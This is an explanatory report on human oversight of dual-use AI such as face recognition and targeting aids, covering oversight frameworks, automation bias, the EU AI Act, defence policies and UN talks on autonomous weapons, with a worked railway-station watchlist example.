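# Human-centred design and human override as safeguards for dual-use AI

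## What dual-use AI and human oversight are

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can serve both civilian and military or security purposes, or both legitimate and harmful ones, with little or no change. The civil-military sense comes from export control. The European Union's export regulation, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, covers items, including software, that have both civil and military uses. It also requires a licence to export cybersurveillance tools that are likely to be used for internal repression, so it recognises the wider sense too, in which a civilian police force can use a lawful tool harmfully.

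Face recognition is a familiar example of dual-use AI. The software compares a face in an image with stored faces and returns a similarity score. The same comparison can unlock a phone, find a missing child or pick out people at a demonstration. A targeting aid is software that finds and ranks possible targets in sensor data for military staff to consider. Its parts may have civilian origins. *Ethical prompting* (2025), an article on assistive technology in war, points to multi-object tracking, a technique for following several people or things in video at once. Carers use it to monitor people with disabilities, but it could also be used for surveillance from drones. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, has no single intended use. It can summarise a hospital's notes or an intelligence service's intercepts, and it can help a programmer find a flaw in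 her own code or someone else's.

The phrase "little or no change" is meant literally. One alarm described in *Ethical prompting* triggers when a wearable sensor registers more than 1.5 g of acceleration within 0.2 seconds. The same hardware and message fields could be used to call a relative to someone who has fallen at home or a medic to a wounded soldier. The article uses the term deployment bias for the mismatch that arises when an organisation applies a system to a problem other than the one its designers had in mind. This mismatch can occur without any malfunction. The developer's tests for the original use may not cover the later one, which is one reason so many proposals include safeguards that rely on the people around the system as well as on the software.

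### The people and the safeguards

In this report, the operator is the person who does the task with the AI system. The overseer has the job of monitoring the system and intervening, and may be the operator or someone else. The affected community consists of people who do not operate the system but are subject to an organisation's use of it or suffer from its errors. Many of these systems are decision-support systems, which rank, flag or recommend but leave the formal decision to a person.

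Five safeguards recur in proposals for keeping people in charge:

- Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs, abilities and working conditions of the people who use it or feel its effects, and testing it with them. It guards against a tool that works in the laboratory and fails in the patrol car, or that harms people whom nobody consulted.
- An explanation is information about how or why a system produced an output, in a form the reviewer can use. It guards against a reviewer accepting a wrong output because she has nothing to check it against.
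- An override is a person's replacement or rejection of a system's output or action. It guards against an error going through after someone has noticed it. A stop function is broader and halts the whole system.
- A fallback is what the system or organisation does when the AI fails, when someone stops it, or when it loses contact with its overseer. It guards against a gap in which nobody and nothing is doing the task safely. One possible fallback is a handover, the passing of control from the system to a person while the task is running.
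- Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, answer for it and bear consequences. It guards against harm for which everybody involved can point to somebody else.

These safeguards depend on one another, because overrides and explanations are of little use unless people can both tell which outputs are wrong and act on that knowledge.

### Approval, veto and supervision

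Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI system and giving them the power to intervene, in order to reduce harm. It can take the form of approval, where the system does not act until a person agrees; veto, where it acts unless a person objects in time; or supervision, where a person watches it run and can step in.

The practical difference shows when the person does nothing, perhaps because she is overloaded or the radio link has dropped. The action does not happen under approval but goes ahead under veto, and under supervision the system continues what it was doing.

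Most of the public debate uses looser terms based on a "loop". Human Rights Watch's campaign report *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, which is approval. A weapon with a human on the loop acts while an operator watches and can override it, which covers both veto and supervision. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without any human input. Official terms do not match these categories exactly. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compared them with the 2012 United States directive and found that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers human-supervised weapons. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* add "human-in-command", which usually means authority over whether and when to use a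 system. In machine learning, "human in the loop" often refers instead to people who label data or correct a model during training.

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position but not whether she can do anything useful there. *Losing Humanity* made this point early by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter. Similarly, an officer who must click "confirm" on every recommendation, with four seconds for each, is in the loop by any definition, but her approval can mean just as little.

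The loop phrases also encourage the idea that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, treats control and automation as two separate dimensions and aims for a high level of both. The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* likewise favours degree of control over level of automation as a guide for designers. It gives the example of a driver who chooses whether to use automated parking, and so loses no control when the car parks itself.

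### Layers, levels and aims of oversight

The most complete recent framework for human oversight is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers who met at a seminar in 2025. *Keeping an Eye on AI* defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

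Under this definition oversight must be "deliberate", so an organisation has it only if it has designated people for the role, trained them and given them a place in its structure. Assuming that somebody would notice if things went wrong, as organisations commonly do, is not enough.

The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In a police face search, the task layer consists of the job of identifying a man in camera footage, the recognition software, the officer who runs the search, and the force's rules and procedures. The oversight layer is meant to reduce the risks that the task layer creates. It has its own people, tools (such as a log of searches or a warning when an image is too poor to use) and organisational limits, such as the time the force allows for a review. The layers describe roles, so one officer can belong to both if she runs the search and also checks the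 result.

Oversight happens at three levels at least. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when an officer rejects a match. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs over days or weeks and changes the system or the way people work with it. For example, an analyst might notice a pattern that no single match would reveal, such as wrong matches clustering among women or in night-time footage, and have the developer retrain the software. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations, for instance by barring a use the contract does not permit. The levels inform one another, since an officer who keeps rejecting similar matches can report them upwards even though she cannot repair the software.

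Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Even this is difficult, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, lists reliable handover among the myths about automated decisions. According to Fox Rothschild's summary, *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), most systems cannot accurately detect when they have reached their limits, so they may keep control when they should give it up.

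Error detection is more demanding, because the overseer must spot a bad output that looks like any other and decide whether to override it. Synergy, as the framework uses the term, is the most demanding. It requires the person to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones so well that the person and the AI together outperform either one alone.

Two rates help distinguish these last aims. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-override rate is the share of right outputs that she overrides. In an invented example, a system returns 100 matches, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer rejects 7 of the 10 wrong matches and 9 of the 90 right ones, for a hit rate of 70% and a false-override rate of 10%. The force now acts on 3 wrong matches instead of 10, which benefits the people it would have wrongly suspected. But it also loses 9 right matches, so the total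 number of mistakes rises from 10 to 12.

Review lowers the total number of errors only if the hit rate divided by the false-override rate exceeds the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. Here that ratio is 9 to 1. If the system improved until only one match in 100 was wrong, the ratio would be 99 to 1, and the reviewer would have to be much more discerning. Review can still be worthwhile when it doesn't lower the total, because a wrongful arrest and a missed lead are not equally bad. But showing that a reviewer catches most errors is not enough to show that review improves decisions.

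The framework has no field results yet. It has been turned into a template and filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. None of these cases came from policing or war. The exercise exposed some confusion, including a hiring process in which two formally designated overseers might each have left the job to the other. This is good evidence that the template helps people think, but it doesn't show that the resulting oversight catches errors.

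### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, which an organisation may learn only after harm has occurred. In an earlier paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues set out conditions that can be checked beforehand. In their account, a person is an effective overseer if and only if she has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she is in command of her own actions) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly).

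A police officer might review a face match after a shop theft. The software searches a database of custody photographs for the face recorded by the shop's camera, and the officer sees the top candidate on her screen next to the camera still.

Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to what happens next. A "reject" button does not give her that power if the software has already sent the candidate's name to a patrol, or if her sergeant routinely reinstates the matches she rejects. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because she only seems to influence the outcome. A button that is available for only a second also gives her no power in practice.

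Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her decision situation to reduce the risk, even if her knowledge is not perfect. She needs to see the original image and judge its quality, to know what the similarity score does and does not measure, and to know what will follow if she accepts or rejects. Facts outside the software may settle the matter, such as a record that the candidate was in prison on the day of the theft. The order in which she receives the information also matters, because someone who sees the system's answer first tends to notice whatever fits it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest that overseers might form their own view before they see the output.

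The paper defines self-control as her ability to choose any course of action open to her and carry it through. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. After 199 unremarkable matches on a night shift, her attention may wander on the next one however hard she tries.

Fitting intentions are the least technical condition and perhaps the easiest to overlook. The officer should want to reduce the risk of a wrongful arrest while giving due weight to solving the theft. Her force may weaken that intention if it rewards arrests, because she needs a suspect as the investigator but is also supposed to doubt the match as the overseer. Accountability can improve or weaken her oversight. She may be more careful if she knows she must justify her decision, but if she has to write a report only when she overrides the system, it is easier for her to accept a doubtful match.

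Oversight fails if any one of the four conditions is missing, so the list can be used to check which condition a proposed safeguard supplies. Explanations, for instance, mostly serve epistemic access and do not help an officer whose rejections have no effect. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, connects the conditions to the overseer's job. For example, stimulating work and some autonomy support self-control, though designers may be unable to keep out people with bad intentions.

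The conditions also affect who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes a person morally responsible. If they are right, an officer whose rejections everyone ignores is not morally responsible for the arrest that follows, even if she signed the form. They warn against using this account to decide legal responsibility, since legal definitions vary.

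They don't specify how much power or knowledge is sufficient. They call the vagueness intentional, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things. A checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), ties the answer to risk, with more formal and fail-safe oversight where the danger to people's rights is high. That is sensible, but it gives no threshold, which leaves organisations wide discretion to call their reviewers effective.

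### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. The officer might accept a match even though the candidate's ears are plainly the wrong shape, or never look at the ninth photograph because the software ranked it ninth. Experimenters measure the effect by planting wrong outputs among correct ones.

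Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Automation bias first damages epistemic access, because the person stops looking for the facts she would need. Later it can also damage self-control or intentions. People also make the opposite mistake and override accurate outputs out of distrust or overconfidence, so warning them to trust the system less may replace one kind of mistake with another.

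The underlying problem is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft flight decks, where engineers had automated the routine work and kept an operator for emergencies. She argued that designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as possible and leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest ones, and often has little support for doing them.

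An operator's ability to take over from an automated system declines while the system does the work. Manual skill fades without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than average from an operator whose skills have declined. She also lacks a current picture of the process, because a sudden takeover leaves no time to build one. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

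Monitoring the machine is no easier. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

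Only some of this applies to the officer with the face match. She has no running process to stabilise, and she can often take an hour if her force lets her. The crew of an armed drone is much closer to the operators in Bainbridge's control room. The loss of skill does apply to the officer, though. If she spends years confirming top-ranked candidates, she gets little practice at comparing faces unaided, which is the skill she needs when the ranking is wrong. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI in general, that using a system may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

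Bainbridge recommended that operators practise, either by taking hands-on control for a short period in every shift or by using a simulator. She observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. For the officer, this would mean regularly comparing faces with no ranking on the screen, which would take up some of the time that the force bought the software to save.

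## Deciding which decisions need a person, and what law and policy require

One AI system may make or inform many decisions, and a person may be essential to some of them but not others. Organisations often describe the whole system as having or lacking human oversight, which hides these differences. Anyone who builds or judges oversight therefore starts by listing the decisions and choosing a human role for each: approval, veto, supervision or no live role.

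### Matching the role to the decision

Whether a decision needs a person depends on how much harm a wrong output would do, whether anyone could undo that harm, how much time there is to decide, and whether a person can make a better decision than the system.

Approval suits decisions that could do serious or permanent harm, provided the reviewer has time to look and information the software lacks. Veto suits decisions where going ahead is the safer default. Supervision suits fast streams of small actions that a person couldn't judge one by one but could see going wrong as a whole. If the harm is slight or a person has nothing to add, involving one in real time wastes effort, and control has to come from tests and limits set in advance or from audits afterwards.

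The hardest decisions are those where the potential harm is severe and the person overseeing the system has neither the time nor the knowledge to correct it. Adding an approval button in these cases creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The organisation would do better to restrict the system to conditions where its errors are tolerable, rearrange the task to allow more time, or not use the system.

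A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the reviewer's hit rate and f her false-override rate. Let W be the harm of acting on a wrong output, M the harm of rejecting a right one, and D the average harm that the delay causes per case. Approval then does less harm than letting the system act alone if

p × h × W > (1 − p) × f × M + D

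The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the harm she adds. In the earlier invented example, 10% of matches were wrong, the hit rate was 70% and the false-override rate was 10%. If a wrongful stop is five times as bad as a missed match (W = 5, M = 1), the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.09 + D. Approval is worthwhile as long as D, the harm from the delay, is less than 0.26, about a quarter of the harm of a missed match. For a ship under missile attack, the delay could lead to the loss of the ship.

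The formula requires values for W and M, and a police force may choose different values than the people it stops would. The formula also counts only outcomes, so it will not persuade someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

### A face-recognition watchlist, decision by decision

Suppose a police force puts a camera at the entrance to a railway station. Software compares every passing face with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts nearby officers when a similarity score exceeds a threshold. The table lists the main decisions and a reasonable role for each.

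| Decision | Harm if wrong | Time available | What a person can add | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add someone to the list | Repeated wrongful stops until someone removes the entry | Days | Whether the warrant is valid and the photograph shows the right person | Approval |
| Set the alert threshold | More false alerts or more missed suspects, for everyone who passes | Weeks | Test results and a view on which error is worse | Approval |
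| Discard a face that does not match | A wanted person walks past | Under a second | Almost nothing at this volume | No live role |
| Send an alert | Slight, until an officer acts on it | Seconds | Patterns across many alerts | Supervision |
| Stop the person | Fear, humiliation, perhaps force; only partly reversible | About a minute | The live face, apparent age and height | Approval |
| Arrest the person | Loss of liberty | Minutes or hours | Identity papers and other records | Approval |
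| Delete an entry when its warrant expires | A wanted person drops off the list; easy to re-enter | Days | Whether a court has renewed the warrant | Veto |

A human veto over deletions protects people on the list better than a requirement for human approval, because a name is removed if nobody acts. If deletion needed approval, a clerk who forgot to give it could leave people on the list for years.

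An alert does little harm by itself only if officers treat it as a prompt to look, so its classification depends on how they respond. If they stop whomever the software picks, the alert is the real decision and the approval in the next row is only a formality. The force would have to monitor what its officers do and revise the table accordingly.

Once the roles are chosen, the documentation template in Gaube and colleagues' framework can record how each would work. Its first part describes the task layer: the goal and risks; the system's inputs, autonomy and known failure modes; the people's competence, discretion and intentions; and the organisation's rules. In the watchlist example, the entry for the decision to stop someone would record that the software does badly in poor light, and that the officers on the concourse have the authority to stop people and a professional interest in an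 arrest.

The second part describes oversight at each level separately. In real time, a trained officer in a control room might compare the two images before anyone moves, with a "reject" button that cancels the alert on her colleagues' phones. At the systemic level, an analyst might review the week's stops for patterns, which would require a record of the stops that produced no result. A compliance officer might check that the list contains only people the force may legally look for. The template also includes a question about how the oversight tools could fail, for example if a cancellation reaches the concourse too late.

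The third part, the process, covers what the overseer monitors and how often, how she assesses risk, how she decides, and what she can do. The force would have to write down a rule, such as rejecting any image in which one eye is hidden, and say who can switch the camera off after a run of wrong stops.

Gaube and colleagues add some preconditions to check. For monitoring, the right information must be available, and the overseer must be able to notice and interpret it. For intervention, she must be capable of acting, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. The control-room officer might have two good images and full authority but only eight seconds before the man disappears onto a platform. Her approval is then not feasible, and the force must move the camera further from the platforms, let some people go or give up live alerts. It is much easier to deal with this problem if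 the force finds it while filling in the form, before using the system in a station.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement. Article 5 also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for narrow purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes.

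The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. The rule on human oversight has five paragraphs in the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A provider cannot leave its customers to work out how to oversee a system that wasn't designed for it.

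Under paragraph 2, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the watchlist, such misuse could include officers treating an alert as proof of identity.

Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. A provider could therefore meet part of the duty by giving instructions, and the protection would depend on whether the deployer follows them.

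Paragraph 4 lists what the assigned people must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

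The wording on automation bias is weak because a person can be aware of the tendency and still succumb to it. More generally, the paragraph requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch them.

Paragraph 5 is stricter and applies only to remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article does not specify whether the second person may see the first one's answer, although a second check adds little if she copies it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt, but only where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The exemption can therefore benefit the authorities that have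 the most use for such systems and the power to detain people.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This matches part of Sterz and colleagues' account of an effective overseer, since authority gives the overseer causal power and competence gives them epistemic access. But the article sets no minimum time per case or maximum workload, and it doesn't address incentives. A police force could meet its wording by assigning oversight to a well-trained officer whom it rewards for arrests. The Act's duties on logs, impact assessments and explanations to individuals concern accountability.

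None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws regulate.

### What defence policies require

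Defence ministries have written their own rules, mostly as broad principles. The best known is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023. According to the Pentagon's summary, a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The weapon must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, and its users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

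The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have long argued that a person can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon, without approving each target it later selects. A commander who sends a loitering drone to attack radars in a given area for one hour has used judgment in that sense. Whether that judgment is enough depends on what else might enter the area during that hour.

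Even the Pentagon describes its own policy inconsistently. Its directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human input. Yet a department statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, attributes part of the confusion to the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

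NATO's version is governability, one of six principles in its 2021 AI strategy. It calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This is close to supervision with a stop function. The principle doesn't specify how quickly the stop function must work or who controls it, and such a function is of little use when a missile arrives in ten seconds.

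The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, is more procedural. It requires project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for them. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy asks for "context-appropriate human involvement". Much like the American wording, this does not specify how much involvement is required. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence gives advice on testing, standards, human factors, ethics and law. It is not binding, and each government can choose the human role for its own systems.

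General principles may still shape what engineers build, if organisations follow them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, looked at this in October 2026. Its auditors surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's six responsible-AI tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office responsible for education about the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were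 at an early stage, so the figures don't show how common these problems are across the department.

### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting.

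The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Giving people a purely supervisory role would satisfy that definition. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the update shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

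The Pentagon's targeting doctrine has already moved in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, described a revision that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. According to the revision, humans currently initiate actions, but it envisages future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring", so that people would supervise actions rather than approve them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for the results. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be consistent with the revision, since the official was describing current practice.

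Congress may write the existing standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would make it harder for a defence secretary to delete the phrase, but it would not clarify what the phrase means.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

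A supplier can also try to impose a human role by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in its operations against Iran. According to NDTV, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

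The June memorandum takes the government's side of that argument. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that military personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as an order to terminate contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it requires a pattern of conduct.

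The government has a serious argument that troops should not rely on a tool a company could switch off during an operation, and that voters can hold a president to account but not a chief executive. But the developer may know best where its model fails, and when the official standard is as loose as "appropriate", a contract may be the only firm limit. Even so, a contractual limit is a poor substitute for a public rule, because it lasts only until the customer switches to a competitor that doesn't insist on it, and the memorandum orders faster adoption of models from multiple vendors.

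### Should the human role be fixed?

The case for a fixed human role begins with the law of war. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. These duties depend on context, such as whether a truck outside a depot is delivering shells or bread. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. If she doesn't know that, it is hard to see how she can judge whether a particular strike is proportionate, and it is harder to hold her responsible for the result.

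There is also a practical argument for a fixed rule. Commanders under pressure will tend to decide that less human judgment is "appropriate", and an outsider can hardly prove them wrong. It is easier to check whether a person approved the target, although approval alone doesn't show that the person thought about it.

However, a fixed human role can slow decisions, and in war speed can decide who survives. The new American doctrine states that the pace of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In mid-2026, British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", and other NATO countries were debating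 a similar relaxation. In Ukraine, Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and AI-guided drones can increasingly choose their own targets when that happens. If a human had to approve every target, these drones could not attack after losing the link.

Automation might also save civilians. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. That supports using more AI in targeting, but not removing the reviewer, because this use of AI relies on a person to check the anomalies.

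The argument from speed is strong for some decisions and weak for others. A crew defending a ship from incoming missiles has seconds to act, and its targets are objects. Staff planning a strike on a building often have hours or days, and the building may contain people no sensor has seen. They have that time even if the adversary doesn't care about human control. It therefore makes more sense to debate classes of decision than whole armed forces. An exception for missile defence need not extend to planned strikes. Drones under jamming are the difficult case in between, because a wrong choice can kill people and a person with a working link could have made a better one.

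### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

In early September 2026 a group of government experts finished drafting elements for a possible agreement. American and Russian diplomats had removed several safeguards in a closed session of about 15 hours, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which cites the Washington Post and its three anonymous sources. The deleted safeguards included requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란*, a Korean account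 of the same reporting, notes that the deleted provisions resembled parts of Directive 3000.09. The United States appears willing to accept such language in a policy it can revise alone, while opposing it in an international text.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran through the final night. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), even though its own forces depend on drones under jamming.

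The compromise gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiating an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee resolution the month before. An agreed text is therefore unlikely before 2028, and it may not be binding. Existing humanitarian law applies in the meantime, but no treaty specifies the human role in an autonomous attack.

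### When the same system changes hands

Suppose an EU country's army buys the station's watchlist software and uses it at a checkpoint abroad. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether or not they are modified and whatever kind of organisation is involved.

The product's design may still give some protection when an army uses it. If the vendor sells the same version to police forces, Article 14 will have shaped its design, and the army's copy will still have the stop button and the comparison screen. If the vendor builds a military-only version, the Act requires neither. In both cases, the army does not have to meet the staffing duty in Article 26(2) or have two people verify a match, and no law has to find that verification disproportionate first. Yet the possible harm is greater in army use, where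 a false match at a checkpoint may lead to detention without a lawyer, or to a shooting.

The exclusion exists because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because the Act's recitals describe international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force. International law does govern the soldier's conduct, but it has no equivalent of Article 14's list of what an overseer must be able to do. Under the recitals, the Act does apply if the army lends its system to the police for a civilian event, even temporarily.

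A change of mission within a single government can also weaken oversight. The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs border control and immigration enforcement, revised its internal AI policy in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the policy still forbids arrests based solely on AI output and requires human oversight for "high-impact" uses. But the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the waiver complies with law and government-wide policy and the reasons are recorded.

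The same policy directs the department to share its AI models across its own agencies and the rest of government. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that staff would review a model for one mission and another agency would then use it for a different one. The second agency would need its own list of decisions that require a person, because a face match that helps an officer find a lost child may start a deportation when another agency uses it.

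## Involving operators and affected communities in the design

A list of which decisions need human involvement is only as good as its writers' knowledge of the job. For example, an officer on a station concourse knows that radios fail near the platforms, and a man whom police have stopped twice because he resembles a wanted person knows how hard it is to get a record corrected. Human-centred design is a way to get such knowledge into a system while it is still easy to change.

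### The design cycle in ISO 9241-210

The main international standard for this work is ISO 9241-210, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019). ISO's catalogue page lists this edition as current after a review in 2025. The standard, whose text is identical in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023), sets out four linked activities: understanding the context of use, specifying the user requirements, producing design solutions and evaluating them. The team repeats whichever steps the evaluation shows are necessary.

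The context of use consists of the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their physical, technical, social and organisational surroundings. For the station watchlist, designers might spend several shifts with the officers who receive the alerts. They would then write a description recording that officers read alerts on a phone while walking, that glare from the low sun obscures the camera's image at five o'clock, and that a passenger reaches the platform eight seconds after the camera captures him. The standard also requires the description to identify other groups with a stake in the system, such as the passengers.

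The second activity turns this description into testable requirements. The standard gives the example that 90% of intended users can divert an incoming call to voicemail. A requirement for the watchlist might be that nine in ten officers reject a planted wrong match within eight seconds, in evening light. Passengers might want to require that anyone stopped by mistake learns why and is free to go within two minutes. Where requirements conflict, as speed and accuracy often do, the team should resolve the conflict and record its reasons.

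Design solutions begin as sketches, scenarios and rough mock-ups. The standard recommends starting simply, because a team that has spent heavily on a detailed prototype may be reluctant to change it. At this stage the team also divides the work between people and software. The standard warns against automating everything the technology can do and leaving the rest to the users, a practice Bainbridge criticised in industrial plants.

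Users should evaluate the prototype by carrying out tasks with it, not just watching a demonstration. Experts can also check a design against guidelines, which is quicker, but their results are less reliable the more their knowledge and experience differ from the users'. If the officers in the trial cannot judge a match in time, the team may have to return to the first step. Evaluation continues after release through incident reports, log files and surveys.

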